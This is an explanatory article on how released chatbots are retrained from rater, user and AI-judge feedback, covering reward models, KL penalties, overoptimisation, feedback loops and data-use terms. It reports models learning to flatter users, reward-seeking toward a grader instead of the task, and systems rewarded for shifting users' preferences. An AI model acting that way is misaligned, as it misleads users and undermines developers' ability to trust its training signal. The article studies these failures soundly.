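# Tuning released AI models with human and AI feedback

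## How a released model is updated with feedback, and how research practice differs

A large language model writes text by predicting one piece of a word after another. Its developer first trains it on a very large amount of text, then adjusts it to answer questions and follow instructions. After release, companies that run chatbots retrain their models on judgments of the models' own answers, made by paid raters, users and other AI models. This further training is called post-deployment tuning, and the developer releases the result as an updated version of the model.

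Such updates are frequent. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after it launched the model in ChatGPT in May 2024, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's models for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Companies do not always tell users about an update. OpenAI gave no advance notice of the one in April 2025 because it expected the difference to be subtle.

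Tuning a model with feedback assumes that easily collected judgments reflect what users need. Where that assumption might fail depends on how those judgments change the model.

### One update, step by step

Nie and colleagues give an unusually complete account, which broadly matches what OpenAI has disclosed about ChatGPT. Each cycle starts with logging, in which the developer stores users' prompts, the model's responses and what the users did next. A user signal is any user action that the developer interprets as feedback. Signals can be explicit, such as a thumbs-up, or implicit, such as continuing the conversation. Meta's team experimented with five signals: whether the user continued within ten minutes, reacted with a "love" emoji, gave a thumbs-up, gave a thumbs-down, or wrote feedback.

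Daily traffic is far too large to train on, so Meta's team filtered it. They first removed material that failed privacy and safety checks. They then converted prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and removed near-duplicates. Finally, they required at least a tenth of the sample to be opening turns, because first impressions matter to the product, and allowed no single character to supply more than 3 percent of the conversations. These choices affect which users the next model will suit, since a sample proportional to traffic would have tuned it mainly for fans of the most popular characters.

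The next step is labelling by raters, who are paid to judge responses by written guidelines. At Meta, each rater saw the character's description, the conversation so far and one or more candidate responses. The rater might answer set questions, such as whether a response was a needless refusal or repeated a stock phrase, choose the more engaging of two responses, or rewrite a poor one. Some raters worked through stored conversations, while others chatted with the character and judged each turn as it came. The team also screened the pairs for differences in length and number of emoji, so that training would not favour responses just for being long or full of emoji.

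Raters cannot judge every response that training produces. The developer therefore trains a reward model, a separate model that predicts the verdict and can score new responses automatically. When the verdicts are choices between two responses, the usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, and the gap between two numbers sets the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first response to the second:

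$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two points 88 percent. Training then minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions miss. With $y_c$ for the response the rater chose and $y_r$ for the one the rater rejected, the pairwise loss is

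$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response one point below, the loss is 1.31, and training shifts the scores to correct the order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. A high score therefore means that raters would probably prefer this response to others like those in the data, but it doesn't establish that the response is good.

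User signals seldom come in pairs. A user usually sees one response and reacts to it, or does nothing. For such data the reward model is a yes-or-no classifier, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{signal}} = -\big[\,s \log \sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log\big(1-\sigma(u(x,y))\big)\big]$$

Here $u(x,y)$ is the classifier's score, and $s$ is 1 if the signal occurred and 0 if it did not. The loss shrinks as the predicted probability of the signal approaches $s$. If the signal is a thumbs-up, a delighted user who closed the app without touching the button counts as 0, the same as a bored one. Meta's team found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering and kept the raters' preferences as its main reward.

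Once the reward models are trained, the developer can update the chat model itself. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example responses. Meta's team produced many of these examples by rejection sampling, in which a model generated several responses to a logged prompt, the reward model scored them, and the best one was added to the training set if its score passed a threshold. The team then ran a short stage of direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. They used this stage to fix urgent safety and style problems.

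Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the model further. The model in training, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible response. It writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The number that this process raises is called a reward signal. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the final model's behaviour.

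A reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it learned from, and a policy that simply chased the score could wander far outside that range. The usual brake is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, often the policy's own starting point. Reinforcement learning then maximises

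$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The objective is the average score of the policy's responses minus $\beta$ times the average logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. A response that is now ten times as likely as before adds about 2.3 to the divergence before averaging, so when $\beta$ is 0.1, it needs 0.23 extra points of reward to offset the penalty.

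The strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model varies a great deal. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set its coefficient at 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their divergences typically stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely exceeded a tenth of a point, and they suspected that it was unnecessary. Meta's reference model was a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints (versions saved during training), which slows the policy's drift but does not keep it close to the initial model.

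Each training run produces several candidate checkpoints, and developers use offline evaluation to narrow them down before users try any of them. Meta's checks included public benchmarks, side-by-side comparisons by people, and the share of prompts on which a reward model rated the new version's response above the old one's. Meta trained one preference model that scores each response separately and another that compares two responses directly. It used only the first for reinforcement learning but both for evaluation, because a policy that has learned to exploit one may not be able to exploit the other. OpenAI also runs safety tests and has its own staff try the models.

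The remaining candidates go to an A/B test, a randomised comparison in which different users get different model versions. Meta typically gave 10 percent of traffic to the new version and 10 percent to the current one, and compared behaviour over seven days. Engagement breadth was the average share of periods in that week in which a user engaged at all, and engagement depth was the average amount of engagement among users who did. Random assignment separates the effect of the model from the effects of season or publicity. However, the test measures only what the developer chose to count, and counting engagement does not show whether users got correct answers.

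The developer then releases the new version to everyone or abandons it. A release can be reversed, as when OpenAI rolled back its April 2025 update within days because the model had begun to flatter users. After a release, new logs record conversations with the updated model. This creates a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape the data later used to train it.

A released model does not usually learn during a conversation. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides applied reinforcement learning into learning while a system runs, analysis between deployments, and redeployment. Chatbot tuning relies mainly on the last two. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), about a public chatbot from Meta, states that training happens in successive large batches and that the model in use stays fixed. Batches can be months apart, or about five hours apart at Cursor, which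 makes a code editor.

### What raters, users and AI judges can see

Two projects from 2022 set the pattern for training models on raters' judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, hired after a screening test, wrote example answers and then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs. OpenAI trained a reward model on the pairs, then used it to train the language model through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

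In Anthropic's project, crowdworkers chatted with a model about any task they liked and chose the more helpful of two responses at every turn. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. From these sessions, the model could learn what to avoid but not how to reply skilfully to a dangerous request, and Bai and colleagues found early policies that recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

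Raters can compare responses and apply a guideline, and a developer can correct them when they misread it, but they do not know the purpose behind the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not written the prompts and could mistake what the author wanted. Raters often do not know whether an answer is true, either. Anthropic's researchers told crowdworkers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and noticed that the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing broken web links. Judgements also differ from person to person. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

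A user knows what the question was for, and may find out later whether the answer worked. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for replacing raters' feedback with users' because experts who follow a guideline may not share the public's priorities. Before chatbots, recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or post) were already learning from clicks, views and likes, and web search engines were also learning from use.

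BlenderBot 3x was an early attempt to apply the idea to a large chatbot. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* how they built it from public conversations with BlenderBot 3. Adults in the United States talked to the bot on an open website and could give any message a thumbs-up, or a thumbs-down with a reason. Users rated about 4.5 percent of the bot's messages. By a rough automatic count, about 30 percent of the conversations were adversarial or toxic.

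The team then had crowdworkers judge a sample of the same messages. They rated 90 percent of the liked messages good, compared with 82.5 percent of those with no reaction, so a thumbs-up was weak evidence that a message was good. The complaints are harder to interpret. Crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with 46 percent of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate, or 53 percent of those flagged as nonsensical. Some of those users were surely testing or misleading the bot. Others may have known something about their own question that the crowdworkers couldn't tell from the transcript.

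Xu's team trained a reward model on the crowdworkers' labels and the users' feedback, then used it to make good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. Raters judged 94.4 percent of the new model's responses good, up from 85.3 percent. This is a clear gain, but it was measured by the crowdworkers' standard of a good response rather than by that of the users whose reactions supplied the data.

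Users rarely see the other answers the model could have given, and many cannot tell a confident mistake from a fact. They also dislike refusals. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on heart-emoji reactions and found that it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

The remaining source of verdicts is the AI judge, a language model prompted or trained to score another model's responses. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, was an early case. AI feedback replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still labelled helpfulness. The judge's instructions can be short. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reproduces one prompt that shows the judge a conversation and a response, lists tests for whether the response is discriminatory, helps with an illegal act or gives sensitive advice without care, and requires a yes or a no.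 Another prompt shows a Reddit question with two answers and tells the judge to pick the one readers are more likely to upvote, noting that people often upvote what is interesting and entertaining as well as what is helpful.

The harmlessness prompt has the judge apply a standard, while the Reddit prompt has it predict what a crowd would prefer. A judge that predicts this well will reproduce the crowd's tastes, including the bad ones. With either prompt, the judge can read every response in a training run and apply the same wording each time, which no team of human raters could do. But it reads only text, so unless the developer supplies tools or records, it can't determine whether the code ran or the advice helped.

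### Research preference training and product tuning compared

Much of what is publicly known about preference training comes from research projects with hired raters. The projects described so far differ from work on released products in several ways that bear on whether their findings apply to those products.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Anthropic's assistant (2022) | BlenderBot 3x (2023) | Meta's characters (2024–25) |
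|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | About 40 contractors | Crowdworkers | Public users and crowdworkers | Trained annotators, with user signals in support |
| Form of verdict | Rankings, split into pairs | Pairs | Single labels | Pairs and single yes-or-no signals |
| Source of prompts | Mostly OpenAI customers trying out models, some raters | Mostly crowdworkers and a prompt-writing model | Public users | Sampled user traffic and internal chats |
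| Age of the data | Mostly responses from earlier supervised models | A fixed set, then weekly additions | About 15 weeks of logs, then frozen | Refreshed for each version |
| Measure of success | Raters' preference, benchmarks | Raters' preference, benchmarks | Crowdworkers' ratings | Users' engagement in live tests |
| Open to outsiders | Method | Method and helpfulness comparisons | Method, conversations and feedback | Method |

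If some topics make people rate more generously, both responses in a pair benefit equally because they answer the same prompt, and the effect cancels out of the pairwise loss. It does not cancel with single labels, so a classifier can lower its loss considerably just by learning which conversations attract reactions. This does not help it choose between two answers to the same question. The heart reactions that Han's team studied did cluster by subject, in companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

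Evidence favours training on prompts from real use. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with two versions of GPT-3, each fine-tuned on a large public collection of language tasks. Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of one version 78 percent of the time and the other 79 percent. The researchers attribute this to the public collections' focus on classification and question answering, which are easy to grade. Those tasks made up only about 18 percent of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. However, the customer prompts came from people trying out models in OpenAI's test interface, and the team excluded data from customers' finished applications.

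Research and product practice are hardest to distinguish by the age of their data. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the two. The reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the one held back, a sign that the policy was exploiting quirks of its scorer. To address this, the team had crowdworkers compare responses from the newest policy, retrained everything, and repeated the process roughly every week for about five weeks. This brings the data closer to on-policy data, meaning responses from the same model version that is training on them.

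To check that the benefit did not come from more data, Anthropic's researchers trained two models on equally large sets of about 44,000 comparisons. One set came only from the original collection, and the other included fresh data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained with fresh data. So Anthropic was already running most of the product cycle in 2022, with hired people in place of users. The InstructGPT paper also says that its last two steps could be repeated indefinitely, although most of its comparisons came from the earlier supervised models.

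The two practices differ more clearly in how they measure success. Benchmarks use answers fixed in advance, and raters judge the response itself, but engagement metrics measure what people do afterwards. Nie and colleagues say that they optimise for product engagement and use public benchmarks only to make sure that general ability does not slip. This suits a product meant for entertainment and companionship. The same metric would be much harder to defend for an assistant that helps with tax or medicine, since a person may come back because the first answer failed.

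Developers differ in how much they release. OpenAI kept InstructGPT's training data and weights private, Anthropic published its helpfulness comparisons, and Meta released more than 353,000 conversations with BlenderBot, along with 155,000 pieces of feedback. Outside teams cannot rerun a live product test with another metric because they have neither the proprietary logs nor the users, so readers depend on what the developer decides to report.

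### Which conversations developers may train on

Each developer's terms determine which conversations it may use to update a model. As of August 2026, OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* states that sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Opting out applies only to new conversations, and OpenAI does not train on temporary chats. It also does not train on data from business customers, or from programmers who build on the model through its API, unless they opt in.

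The October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows the company to train generative models on a user's chats, with help from human reviewers, while a setting called Keep activity is on. The reviewers label responses by assessing whether they were low in quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. In March 2025 the corresponding setting was on by default for adults, according to the notice then in force.

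Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company may train on chats from consumer accounts if the user has chosen to allow it, and may separately use chats flagged in safety review to improve its safety systems. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) documents that the privacy policy changed in August 2025 from training only on the chats of users who had switched training on to training unless users switch it off. Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve its models, and it excludes deleted conversations from future training, according to its *Updates to our consumer terms*. Anthropic's page for commercial customers explains that the company does not train on data from commercial products by default.

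OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all make an exception to training opt-outs when a user gives feedback. If someone who has opted out at OpenAI rates a response thumbs up or down, the company may train on the entire conversation. Google may collect the last 24 hours of chats along with the feedback. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, and a commercial customer who rates a response can also make that chat available for training.

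These are only permissions, so they don't show how much of the material is used in training, but they do suggest which kinds of use it is likely to represent. Most paid work through business accounts is excluded, while personal use is included if people left the default settings alone. People who opted out are represented only by the exchanges they liked or disliked enough to rate.

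## What theory predicts when approval stands in for quality

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a business plan, and the model can give one of two answers. A blunt answer names the plan's main flaw. Its quality is 1.0, but users dislike hearing it, so its average approval is 0.3. A flattering answer mentions the flaw only in passing, and has a quality of 0.7 and an approval of 0.9. The developer rewards both, giving approval a weight $w$:

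$$\text{reward} = \text{quality} + w \times \text{approval}$$

The blunt answer earns $1.0 + 0.3w$ and the flattering one $0.7 + 0.9w$, so the flattering answer wins once $w$ exceeds 0.5. At a weight of 0.6 it leads by only 1.24 to 1.18, but training can turn a small lead into near-certainty. The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

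$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the two answers start out equally likely, the flattering one ends up with a probability of 65 percent when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 99.8 percent when $\beta$ is 0.01.

Real developers have only an estimate of quality from a rater or an AI judge, and that estimate may itself be biased towards pleasant answers. The effective weight on approval can then be higher than the weight developers set.

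### Quality rises, then falls

A reward model only predicts what people would say, so it adds errors of its own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training optimises heavily for an imperfect reward model's score. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. The team then optimised versions of GPT-3 against the small models and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the small model's score kept rising. This decline in the gold score is called overoptimisation.

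They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one. Its divergence follows from $n$ alone:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The response that the reward model ranks highest of all becomes $n$ times as likely, which accounts for the $\log n$. Lower-ranked responses gain less or become rarer, which accounts for the subtraction. With four responses, $d$ is about 0.8 because the divergence is $1.386 - 0.75 = 0.636$. It then grows slowly, reaching 5.9 for a thousand responses ($d$ about 2.4) and 10 for 60,000 ($d$ about 3.2).

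The other method was reinforcement learning. Two formulas fitted the gold score, with constants $a$ and $b$ that differ between the methods:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Under either formula, going further makes the tuned model worse than the one it started from. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it still fit when they tested it at 60,000.

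Noise in the reward model explains part of the shortfall. If the model's score equals true quality plus independent noise with the same variance as true quality, each one-point gain in score brings an average gain of half a point in true quality. This noise makes true quality rise more slowly but cannot make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

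Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from tuning, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. The team warned that this finding about the penalty may depend on their settings.

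In this experiment the gold model is right by definition. A product's labels come from people who may prefer the flattering answer, and more labels will make the reward model better at predicting their approval, not quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this further source of overoptimisation, which their set-up leaves out. They also expected their curves to stop fitting once models could actively manipulate a reward model, which the GPT-3 versions could not do. A product team has no gold score, so it may learn that it has passed the peak only when users react badly. Meta's failed V12 release may be an example.

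Some methods, including the direct preference optimisation that Meta used for urgent fixes, train on preferences without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with these methods. They trained models of three sizes on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries from the dataset. Under weak penalties, most models peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

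Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. Model size mattered more than Gao and colleagues had found. The model with 1 billion parameters overoptimised almost immediately, while the one with 6.9 billion resisted overoptimisation better. The difference may arise because the policy in these methods is also its own reward model. Among models of the same size, those that ranked held-out pairs more accurately did not write better summaries, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the resulting model is good. These findings use GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. If GPT-4 has the same biases that mislead users, true quality may peak earlier than measured quality.

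### Outputs that become training data

Gao's experiment optimised one model against one fixed reward. A product goes through many rounds of optimisation, and three feedback loops connect each version to the next: the model's outputs become training examples, its traffic provides training data for the next reward model, and its behaviour changes the users who give feedback.

Rejection sampling, which trains a model on its predecessor's highest-scoring responses, is a simple case of the first loop. Suppose 2 percent of responses contain a pet phrase, and the reward model's scores lead to those being kept 1.5 times as often as the rest. Each round multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.5, and after ten rounds it appears in 54 percent of responses. The calculation assumes the preference for the phrase stays constant. In a real product, raters may tire of it and mark it down, if the developer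 collects new ratings in time. But such habits can spread widely before then, as the word "goblin" did in the replies of OpenAI's models.

The same reasoning applies to any trait of a response. Let $p$ be the share of responses that have the trait, $\bar r_1$ their average reward, and $\bar r_0$ the average reward of the others. As the developer weakens the KL penalty, so that $1/\beta$ rises, the best policy changes at the rate

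$$\frac{dp}{d(1/\beta)} = p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

A trait spreads whenever the responses that have it score better on average, whether or not the trait causes the higher scores. If accurate answers score better and happen to contain more bullet points, bullet points will spread too. A trait spreads slowly while it is rare and fastest when half the responses have it, so a small early sample could easily miss it.

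Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a much fuller account. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the team tested it on several training set-ups. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking, in which a model aims at whatever its grader will score highly instead of at the intended task. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a toy mathematical model, similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

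Evidence that this happens in real models is mixed. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions were more likely to do what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 was trained differently from o3, so both results may be right.

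The theory helps less with traits that nobody has noticed yet, because someone must think of a trait and find a way to count it before they can measure the pressure on it. Product teams count flattery and refusals because users have complained about them.

### Feedback from old versions and few users

A developer trains the next reward model on logs from the current version, so the reward model has never seen the new kinds of response that reinforcement learning then produces. Fresh verdicts help, as the Anthropic project showed, and Gao and colleagues estimated by how much. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula becomes

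$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k)$$

Going from one round to fifteen adds $2.7\,bd$ to final quality, while another fifteen rounds add only $0.7\,bd$. More rounds don't change the constant $a$, which includes the loss due to noise. The formula also assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The first assumption fails if the people who give feedback on a product change from one version to the next.

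Fresh logs are also limited to what the current version wrote. If a reward model wrongly gives short answers low scores, the policy stops writing them. Users then have no short answers to react to, so nothing in the logs corrects the mistake. A developer can avoid this by showing some users responses that the policy would rarely give, at the risk of annoying them.

Most users also never react at all, and even a large number of ratings will mislead if the people who leave them are unusual. The probability of a thumbs-up is the product of two things:

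$$P(\text{thumbs-up} \mid y) = P(\text{satisfied} \mid y) \times P(\text{presses the button} \mid \text{satisfied}, y)$$

Suppose a plain answer satisfies 80 percent of users, and 3 percent of those satisfied users press the thumbs-up button, giving it 2.4 thumbs-ups per hundred users. A flattering answer satisfies 60 percent, but 10 percent of those users press the button, giving it 6. A classifier trained on these clicks will correctly predict that the flattering answer gets more of them, and reinforcement learning will favour the answer that satisfies fewer people. More data of the same kind only strengthens that prediction. Statistical reweighting can help if users' tendency to press the button depends on things the developer records, such as age or country, but here it depends on the answer and on satisfaction, which the developer doesn't record.

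Some users leave altogether. Gazi and colleagues mention people who delete a health app because it delivers its prompts badly. After they leave, the logs cover only users who tolerated the prompts. Similarly, if a chatbot's long answers drive away users in a hurry, long answers will soon look popular in its logs. Theories of preference training usually treat feedback as a fair sample of the people the model serves, but in a product, users who give no feedback and users who leave both undermine that assumption.

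### Users changed by the model

The people who stay may change as well. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions of this kind, which alter the outcomes they are about. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. Ordinary retraining fits each new model to the data that its predecessor brought about:

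$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a data point $Z$. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is scored on the data it brings about. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin flip to show that the two can differ. A feature $X$ equals 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability of heads is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. Here $\mu$ is the coin's own bias, and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the prediction pulls the outcome towards itself.

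Let $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both be 0.2. When $X$ is 1, the undisturbed coin comes up heads 70 percent of the time, and a model fitted to it has $\theta = 0.2$. Releasing that model changes the coin's odds, so retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, approaching the stable value $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$. At that value, the model predicts heads 75 percent of the time, which is exactly right because the model has changed the odds. The optimal value is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.33. That model predicts 83 percent when the true rate is 77 percent, yet its average squared error is lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its overestimate moves the odds further from fifty-fifty and makes the outcome easier to predict.

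A reward model that predicts users' reactions can be well calibrated after several updates because users have adapted to the product. Accuracy cannot rule this out. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can actively shape the data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and discusses whether such predictors are valuable.

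Repeated retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

In this general result, $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift for a given change in parameters, $L$ limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature. When the condition fails, retraining can go back and forth forever. In the simplest example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0. A developer would see something similar if users complained that the model was too cold after one update and too gushing after the next.

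The loss of a large language model lacks the required curvature, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the theory in terms of a network's predictions instead of its parameters. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that releasing the same model twice produces the same data both times. That assumption is harder to repair, because people remember the models they have used. Users who have spent a year with a flattering chatbot may react differently to a blunt one than they would have at the start.

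Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should maximise when it can change the preferences by which people judge it. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob would rate this at −100. Seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. The running total for showing it at every step depends on which Bob is the judge:

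| Whose preferences count | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −200 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 | 0 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +200 | +300 |

The middle row describes recommender systems that add up engagement as it happens. Converting Bob loses 100 points once and gains 100 at every later step, so it yields a net gain from the third step on, even though the original Bob objects throughout. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

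Planning over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but can create others. Clickbait is rewarded immediately and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it. The bottom row of the table is close to how chatbots learn from raters, who judge a response after reading it. If the response has already won them over through flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving something out, their rating reflects the changed opinion, so even a system that plans for a single step can be rewarded for influencing them.

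Judging everything by people's original preferences, as in the top row, also has a drawback. A system that learned its reward from the converted Bob would keep him converted, even if he began to have doubts. Retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob would give the same answer if asked again. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing. They do not conclude that all influence is bad. A good tutor also changes what a student values, and the mathematics can be identical for good and bad influence.

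The argument about long horizons assumes that a system can discover during training that influencing users increases later reward. Most chatbot training scores one response at a time, which makes slow persuasion hard to learn. But Meta chose between versions by comparing seven days of engagement, so a version that changed users' habits within a week could win even if no training step had rewarded it for doing so. The theory also treats all users alike, while in laboratory experiments some models have learned to target only susceptible users.

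### The case for learning continuously

All these results are reasons not to trust the reward too far, but a model that stops learning gets worse in other ways. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a deployed system should keep learning as long as it receives a reward signal and its surroundings are too complex for it to master. They give four reasons why a fixed policy becomes outdated: the system's own actions change its users or market, outside conditions change, developers and regulators revise their goals, and situations arise that training never covered. A system that is retrained only after its performance has visibly dropped misses everything it could have learned in the meantime.

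One of their main examples is Lyft, the ride-hailing company, which in 2021 began using an algorithm that updates itself from the results of matching drivers with riders. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, annual revenue rose by more than $30 million, and waiting times fell. Before the global launch, Lyft repeatedly switched between the old and new algorithms in live use to measure the difference. Another example is Cursor's rapid retraining of its code-completion model.

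Behdin and colleagues answer several objections. One is that companies already retrain their models. They reply that people decide when and how, while a system that chose its own moment could react sooner. Another is that a fixed model is safer because engineers can test it thoroughly. They reply that a fixed model either deteriorates or needs human intervention, and both carry risks. This second reply is stronger for a robot with wearing joints than for a chatbot. OpenAI could withdraw its April 2025 update within days because it had an earlier version to restore. Behdin and colleagues also recommend keeping fallback policies for such cases.

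Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to cases where a reward signal "exists and can be trusted". They concede that signals can be sparse, delayed or misleading, but they list click-through rates among the reliable ones. Lyft's signal deserves more trust than click-through rates, since a completed ride is close to what the rider, the driver and the company all wanted. A click or a thumbs-up records a reaction at one moment, often before the user can know whether the answer was good. Behdin and colleagues also cite a recommender that changes its users' tastes as an example of why learning must continue. Carroll and colleagues see the same situation as a reason to doubt the reward, because it now comes from users whose tastes the recommender has partly shaped.

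## How well raters, public votes and AI judges measure quality

A reward is only as trustworthy as the judgments it is based on. Those judgments can be noisy, meaning the same answer gets different scores when it is judged more than once, or biased, meaning most of them err in the same direction. Collecting more judgments averages out the noise but does not remove the bias.

### How closely raters agree

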